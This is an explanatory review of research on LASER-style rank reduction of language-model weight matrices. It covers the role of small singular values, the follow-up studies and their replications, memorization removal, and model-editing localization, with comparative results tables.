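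Other research supports the idea that MLP layers adjust how much a model relies on word frequency. According to *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), Stolfo and colleagues identified individual MLP units in 2024 that shift predictions towards or away from overall token frequencies. *The Direction of Ignorance* traces this effect to a single direction in the model's final vector. The further the vector points along that direction, the closer the prediction comes to plain word frequency. The units write to this direction, but no single coordinate of the vector dominates it. Falling back on frequency is sensible when the next token is uncertain, and if LASER weakens this fallback, the edited model would favor specific answers more strongly. Measuring how far the deleted output points along this direction would test this.

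### What random weights would look like

"Noise" can also have a stricter meaning: leftovers from the random numbers that filled the matrix before training. Mathematicians know what the singular values of such a matrix look like. If the entries of a large m by n matrix (with m no larger than n) are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the Marchenko–Pastur law says how the singular values are distributed, and they all fall between

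σ(√n − √m) and σ(√n + √m).

For a matrix the size of GPT-J's U_in, 4,096 by 16,384, the limits are 64σ and 192σ. Before any training, the smallest component is therefore a third as large as the largest. Training can push singular values above or below this range, and either is a sign that the model has learned something.

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow applied this baseline to image classifiers in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022). They shuffled some of the training labels so that they knew exactly which data was wrong. The networks stored the general rule in the components with the largest singular values and the wrong labels mostly in intermediate ones. The smallest components contributed nothing. With 40% of labels shuffled, deleting about 90% of the singular values improved test accuracy by up to 2.5%, and also shrinking the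 large ones raised the best improvement to 6%.

This is the best evidence that cutting small components can undo the effects of bad training data, and it comes close to testing Ash's remark about low-quality text. The average gain grew with the share of wrong labels. But it disappeared when Staats and colleagues trained the networks for much longer, apparently because the rule and the errors became mixed across the components. A standard pretrained image network, vgg19, showed no gain on test images either. Mislabeled images, such as a cat labeled as a truck, are also a different sort of problem from a language model predicting "the" after "in."

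The same group found that the smallest components in language models are not random. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) sorted the singular values of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model into tenths, from largest to smallest. For one type of matrix at a time, they deleted the same tenth in every block and measured the perplexity. Deleting the top tenth raised perplexity the most, but in the MLP matrices, deleting the bottom tenth raised it more than deleting a tenth from the middle. The smallest components also lined up with directions in which the model's internal vectors vary a lot, as one would expect if training had shaped them.

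LASER can't separate components with mid-sized singular values from those with the smallest. Its largest rank reductions remove both, and the removed components probably include random leftovers, learned habits and perhaps some real errors.

The very smallest components are unlikely to store the habit of predicting "the", because the habit forms early in training and those components line up with the data late. Chen and colleagues found that Pythia learns to predict "the" within about ten steps. In the block that Staats and colleagues followed through training, the largest components lined up with the data within the first 1,000 steps and the smallest ones only much later. The habit may be stored in somewhat larger components that LASER still removes, though the two groups looked at different blocks and different sizes of model.

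### Before and after fine-tuning

Staats and colleagues suggest that small singular values may become important only through fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task. This would reconcile LASER with earlier work that found these values essential. Hsu and colleagues reported in 2022 that compressing a model by dropping its small singular values hurt it badly, but they had fine-tuned the model first. Sharma and colleagues removed small singular values from models they had not fine-tuned.

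The supporting experiment used BERT, an older language model, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. When Staats and colleagues deleted the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning the model, its accuracy stayed within the normal variation between runs. When they deleted the smallest tenth after fine-tuning, accuracy fell sharply.

The comparison is imperfect because fine-tuning could have repaired the damage in the first case. The model's recovery therefore doesn't show that the deleted components were unimportant before fine-tuning. The Pythia experiment suggests that they can be important, since that model had not been fine-tuned and performed worse without the smallest components of its MLP matrices.

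Fine-tuning may well matter, but it can't be the whole explanation. The edits also differ in other ways. Staats and colleagues cut every matrix in BERT except the embeddings, while LASER usually cuts one matrix, selected by a search because cutting it helps. Sharma and colleagues found that cutting an early MLP matrix harms GPT-J without any fine-tuning, so the choice of matrix alone can reverse the result. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had fine-tuned to follow instructions, still gained about a point from LASER on GSM8K with one or two solved problems.

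The small personal project *Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning* found that the smallest singular values in DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, mattered most early in fine-tuning and less after longer training.

In the February 2025 version of their paper, Staats and colleagues also warn that pruning a model after alignment, the training that makes it helpful and harmless, could erase that alignment. They reason that alignment is a kind of fine-tuning and may lower scores on some tasks, so a rise in accuracy after pruning could mean that some alignment has been lost. They extrapolate from BERT's accuracy on yes-or-no questions. They did not measure, for example, whether any model became less honest or less willing to refuse harmful requests. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version of *Small Singular Values Matter* no longer mentions alignment. It makes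 the narrower claim that after fine-tuning the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum, and adds a mathematical model of how small components can carry more information than larger ones.

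## Does rank reduction reliably recover or erase stored knowledge?

If LASER removes a mix of random noise, learned tendencies and errors, its effect should vary with the task and with how researchers choose the edit. Follow-up work mostly fits this, although few groups have repeated the original experiments.

### A faster way to choose the edit

In the closest follow-up, *Compress to Impress* (October 2025), Sreeram and colleagues, including Sharma, tried to replace LASER's slow search. They used GPT-J, RoBERTa and the same eight tasks, and made three changes.

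First, they rank the matrices before testing any edits. For each singular value σᵢ, they compute how the loss L on the task would respond to a small change in it:

∂L/∂σᵢ = uᵢᵀGvᵢ

G is the gradient, a table of the loss's derivatives with respect to each weight in the matrix. Raising σᵢ by a tiny amount dσ adds uᵢvᵢᵀdσ to the matrix, and the formula gives the resulting change in loss per unit of dσ. For each matrix, they add up the negative derivatives among those for the twenty smallest singular values, then test edits only on the five matrices with the most negative sums.

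The sign of this rule appears to be backwards. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, updates a singular value by subtracting a multiple of its derivative:

σᵢ ← σᵢ − η ∂L/∂σᵢ

Gradient descent therefore increases σᵢ when its derivative is negative, because a stronger component would lower the loss. Sreeram and colleagues treat a negative derivative as a reason to prune the component. If σᵢ is 2 and its derivative is −0.1, deleting the component should, to a first approximation, raise the loss by 0.2. Their code may define the gradient with the opposite sign. If not, the score may work because it finds matrices whose small components affect the task, whether removing them helps or hurts, and the test on real examples then rejects harmful edits. They don't compare their rule with one that uses the opposite sign or picks five matrices at random, so its success is weak evidence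 that a negative derivative identifies components that hurt the task.

The second change is to split a matrix into up to 16 blocks of consecutive rows and reduce the rank of each block separately. Sreeram and colleagues reason that different groups of rows may contain different noise. But the order of the rows is arbitrary, since shuffling them, with matching changes elsewhere in the network, would not change what the model computes. When the researchers grouped RoBERTa's rows by similarity instead, only one of the eight results changed. Splitting the matrix also makes the rank reduction milder, since K blocks of rank j can form a matrix of rank up to K × j.

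Third, they use 100 examples to compute the gradients and choose the edit, whereas LASER uses 20% of the dataset. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy in percent. The slow version searches every matrix and every number of blocks, and the fast version uses all three changes.

| Task | Unedited | LASER | Slow version | Fast version | Speedup of fast version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 13.1 | 24.0 | 24.5 | 24.2 | 93× |
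| HotPotQA | 19.6 | 19.5 | 20.3 | 19.7 | 48× |
| FEVER | 50.2 | 56.2 | 57.8 | 53.3 | 45× |
| Bios Gender | 70.9 | 97.5 | 97.7 | 88.4 | 79× |
| Bios Profession | 75.6 | 82.1 | 82.3 | 77.5 | 57× |
| TruthfulQA | 54.9 | 55.6 | 56.1 | 54.9 | 25× |
| Epistemic Reasoning | 37.1 | 38.3 | 62.9 | 62.2 | 10× |
| WikidataQA | 51.8 | 65.9 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 59× |

The paper reports speedups of up to 52 times and gains of up to 24.6 points, but these come from different versions of its method. The fast version averages a 52-fold speedup on GPT-J, measured by the number of passes through the model. The slow version beats LASER by 24.6 points on Epistemic Reasoning but needs about five times as many passes as LASER.

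The 24.6-point gain doesn't require row blocks either, since ordinary LASER edits also reached 62.9% when Sreeram and colleagues used 100 examples to choose both the matrices and the edit. They suggest that this small dataset is noisy and that its first 20% misled the original search. As with Llama 2's gain on this task, though, the jump from 37.1% to 62.9% could just be a change in the model's default label. Excluding Epistemic Reasoning, the fast version scores 2.3 points below LASER on average, and on TruthfulQA it made no edit.

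### Prompt style and rare facts

Sreeram and colleagues think 100 examples are enough because adaptation is "dominated by prompting style, not dataset size". Question wording and answer type repeat throughout a dataset, while the facts differ between items.

One CounterFact result makes it less convincing that LASER recovers rare facts. Choosing the edit with a hundred prompts lowered accuracy by less than a point (23.2% against 24.0%), even though those prompts contain almost no information about the individual facts in the other 52,600. The prompts do share a format, which can be odd. For example, the paper includes the prompt "The Tracy Morgan show was released on", for which the correct answer is "NBC", though a date would be a more natural continuation. A model can fail this question even if it has stored the network's name, and an edit that makes names more likely than dates and generic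 words would improve accuracy across the dataset.

The argument isn't decisive, because noise in a few components could also hide thousands of facts at once, and 100 prompts might be enough to find those components. LASER's larger gains on rare facts fit both explanations, but rewording the prompts while keeping the facts the same could separate them. If clear wording eliminated most of LASER's gain, prompt style would be the better explanation.

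### Rank reduction with solved examples in the prompt

*Enhancing In-Context Learning Performance with just SVD-Based Weight Pruning* (Yao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best independent support for LASER's main finding. The paper studies in-context learning, where the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model continues the pattern. Yao, Hu and colleagues reduced the rank of all the matrices in one MLP or attention layer at once, in the first two and last two blocks of GPT-J and Llama 2. The models tolerated severe cuts to late layers and sometimes performed best with 99.5% of the rank removed. Severe cuts to early layers reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing.

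They then tried a simple selection rule, picking the latest layer among those with the highest condition numbers. A matrix's condition number is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. They tuned the size of the cut on validation examples and tested it on separate examples. The table shows results for MLP layers, in percent (F1 score for COPA and accuracy for the rest).

| Task | GPT-J | Llama 2 |
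|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 75.3 → 84.4 | 92.3 → 92.6 |
| AGNews (news topic) | 76.4 → 76.9 | 77.0 → 84.9 |
| EmoC (emotion) | 69.0 → 74.3 | 77.1 → 79.1 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 66.5 → 66.5 | 66.7 → 67.5 |
| RTE (entailment) | 56.9 → 58.0 | 56.2 → 57.6 |
| CB (entailment) | 58.2 → 67.3 | 83.6 → 85.5 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 58 → 59 | 57 → 62 |

Reducing the rank of MLP layers improved 13 of 14 results and left one unchanged. In attention layers, it improved seven, left four unchanged and slightly lowered three. This agrees with LASER's finding that rank reduction works better in MLP layers. Some test sets are tiny, however, and GPT-J's nine-point gain on CB amounts to five more correct answers. Yao and colleagues also warn that a reduction that helps on one dataset can hurt on another.

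None of these tasks requires recalling a stored fact, so the results support the claim that the effect is general, but not that it uncovers rare knowledge. The SST-2 gain came with ten solved examples in the prompt, but Chen and colleagues found that LASER stopped helping with arithmetic once the prompt contained four. The benefit seems to depend on both the task and how much guidance the prompt gives.

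Yao and colleagues also offer a theory. In a simplified attention layer, solved examples act like a temporary change to the weights,

ΔW = (Σᵢ W_V hᵢ ⊗ W_K hᵢ) W_Q

where the hᵢ are the vectors of the examples, W_V, W_K and W_Q are attention matrices, and ⊗ turns two vectors into a rank-one matrix. Each layer then resembles one training step on the examples. They derive an upper limit on how much worse the model does on new inputs than on the examples. That limit grows with the size of ΔW, and rank reduction lowers a bound on this size. A cut to a late layer affects fewer of the later steps, which they suggest makes its effect more stable.

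By this reasoning, deleting the largest components should lower the limit even more, but that would wreck the model. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that pruning also reduces what a model can express, but their theory doesn't predict where the benefit outweighs this loss. The theory also can't explain gains on prompts without solved examples, because the sum is then empty and ΔW is zero. Yet they still found such gains on SST-2, and LASER's CounterFact prompts contain no solved examples either.

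### Few independent replications

The other direct tests are small or use a modified method. *TRAWL* (Luo, Patel and colleagues, 2024) decomposes several weight matrices together and reports improvements of up to 16% over unedited models. In *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models*, Elichi and Jbilou (2026) compare LASER with a version that stacks blocks of a matrix into a three-dimensional array. On 500 TruthfulQA items, GPT-J scored 56.4% with their version and 56.0% with LASER, a difference of two items. They describe this as a trend, not a statistically significant result.

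Alappat's *Extending Applications of Layer Selecting Rank Reduction*, a 2024 Stanford student project, reports a less favorable result. Alappat applied about 50 LASER edits to a BERT model fine-tuned for three tasks. The best edit for sentiment raised accuracy from 50.8% to 51.3%, and the one that most improved paraphrase detection lowered the other two scores. Combining edits didn't help. Staats and colleagues found that small components matter in a fine-tuned BERT, so one would expect little benefit from deleting them.

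No independent group appears to have published a rerun of LASER on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The newest models with published results seem to be Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, both from 2024. Newer models may be better at inferring what kind of answer a question calls for, so they may gain less from LASER if it mainly corrects the type of answer.

Two recent studies of related cuts suggest different answers. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) tests deleting small components from the change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix, rather than from the matrix itself. This made classifiers rely less on misleading shortcuts and lowered their accuracy by less than two percentage points. The result fits the idea that small components can hold narrow learned habits, but the tests cover only classification.

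*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that components with small singular values are unusually important in the unembedding matrix, which turns a model's final vector into token probabilities. Removing the smallest 20% of directions raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 more than removing the same number at random, which corresponds to 1.1 to 3.5 times the perplexity. LASER doesn't cut this matrix, so the result isn't a failed replication, but it shows that a component with a small singular value isn't necessarily noise.

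### Removing what only a few texts need

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, sort the parts of a matrix differently, using curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends as the weights change. Near a minimum, a small step of size δ in a direction with curvature c raises the loss by about ½cδ². A direction that many texts rely on has high average curvature. If a direction matters for one memorized passage, the loss on that passage may bend sharply along it, but the loss on other texts stays almost flat, so the average curvature is low.

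To estimate this average for a matrix W, they run about 20 million tokens through the model. They find the main directions vⱼ of the vectors that enter W, with strengths μⱼ, and the main directions uᵢ of the gradients at its output, with strengths λᵢ. They then write the matrix as

W = Σ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, with Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

and estimate each piece's curvature as λᵢμⱼ. They keep the pieces with the highest curvature until these account for 60% of the total, and delete the others. Unlike singular values, which depend only on the weights, this estimate takes the model's real inputs into account.

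Merullo and colleagues tested word-for-word memorization in OLMo-2 7B, whose training data is public. They gave the model 64 tokens from passages it had memorized and checked whether it reproduced the next 48 exactly. They also tested it on the last eight tokens of famous quotations. The curvature edit changed two MLP matrices in each of three late layers, while the SVD edit changed three matrices in one layer.

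| Measure | Unedited | Curvature edit | SVD edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly, % | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Quotations completed exactly, % | 99.9 | 16.1 | 17.5 |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.0 | 22.8 | 22.5 |

Rank reduction can therefore suppress recitation about as well as the curvature edit. But the researchers searched for settings that would suppress it, and they warn that memorized text could resurface after further training. Both edits raised perplexity by nearly a fifth, far more than LASER did on GPT-J.

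Small singular values don't reliably indicate memorized text either. In the last layer, the tenth of singular directions with the largest singular values responded 26% more strongly to memorized passages than to other text. Merullo and colleagues also note that low-rank edits can make a model drop function words such as "the", which they saw in two generated texts. One would expect such omissions if the edit weakened the model's tendency to predict those words.

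The curvature edit harmed factual recall. The model kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions whose answers were in the prompt, but only 74–86% on questions that required a stored fact and 66–74% on mathematics. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out every step correctly and then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't say whether the model had memorized such sums or computed them with a fragile mechanism.

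Merullo and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed for common relations, such as a country and its largest city, but fell by 78% for the rarest ones, such as a company and its chief executive. LASER showed the opposite pattern on CounterFact, with the largest gains for facts that rarely appeared in the training data. The two studies measured frequency differently, since Sharma and colleagues counted passages about each fact, while Merullo and colleagues ranked whole relations using an approximate measure from an earlier OLMo model.

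The results don't directly contradict each other. Sharma and colleagues chose a single matrix because cutting it raised accuracy, while Merullo and colleagues chose six because cutting them stopped recitation. A search for edits that improve answers will pass over those that erase facts. A model's CounterFact score also rises when it names a language instead of outputting "the", which could outweigh the loss of some facts. Counting the correct answers lost after each edit, on prompts with a clear format, would show how much knowledge the edit removes.

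The same paper has a clearer case of denoising in an image classifier. The researchers gave 10% of the training images random labels, and the network memorized most of them. The curvature edit reduced the share of these images that received the memorized label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share that received the true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. An SVD edit raised the true-label share to 58.9%. Deleting weights recovered correct answers in place of stored errors, as Sharma and colleagues propose for language models, but the researchers had introduced these errors themselves.

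### Changing one fact

LASER changes a model's behavior across a whole dataset and gives the user no control over which facts it recovers. Model editing instead targets a single fact. In 2022, Meng and colleagues treated an MLP output matrix as a lookup table and added a rank-one matrix to it so that a model would, for example, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, ideally without changing anything else. They built CounterFact to test such edits, so it contains paraphrases of each prompt.

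*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) follows 10,000 small edits to Llama 3 with AlphaEdit, a more recent editing method. As the edits accumulated, the weight matrix's largest singular directions rotated and the model's general language abilities collapsed. This fits LASER's choice to preserve the largest components, but it doesn't prove that the rotation caused the collapse, since the two were only observed together.

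Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide where to edit. They disrupted the model's processing of the subject in the prompt, restored the original vectors at one layer, and checked whether the right answer returned. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that causal tracing was little help in predicting which layer would be best to edit. A successful edit at a layer doesn't confirm that the layer stores the fact because, as they point out, it doesn't show that the layer was necessary or that editing another one would have worked less well.

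In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at a given location and found that edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the full model. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that its location encodes the behavior.

An optimized edit can write new information into a model, but LASER only deletes, so whatever lets the edited model answer correctly must already be in the remaining weights. The deletion doesn't show where it is, or whether the deleted part stored a wrong answer.

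On FEVER, LASER's best edit to GPT-J was in block 24 and gave 56.2% accuracy. Sreeram and colleagues got 57.8% by editing block 10 and 56.0% by editing block 6. All three blocks might contain similar interference, or each edit might only change how often the model answers "true" rather than "false". Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.
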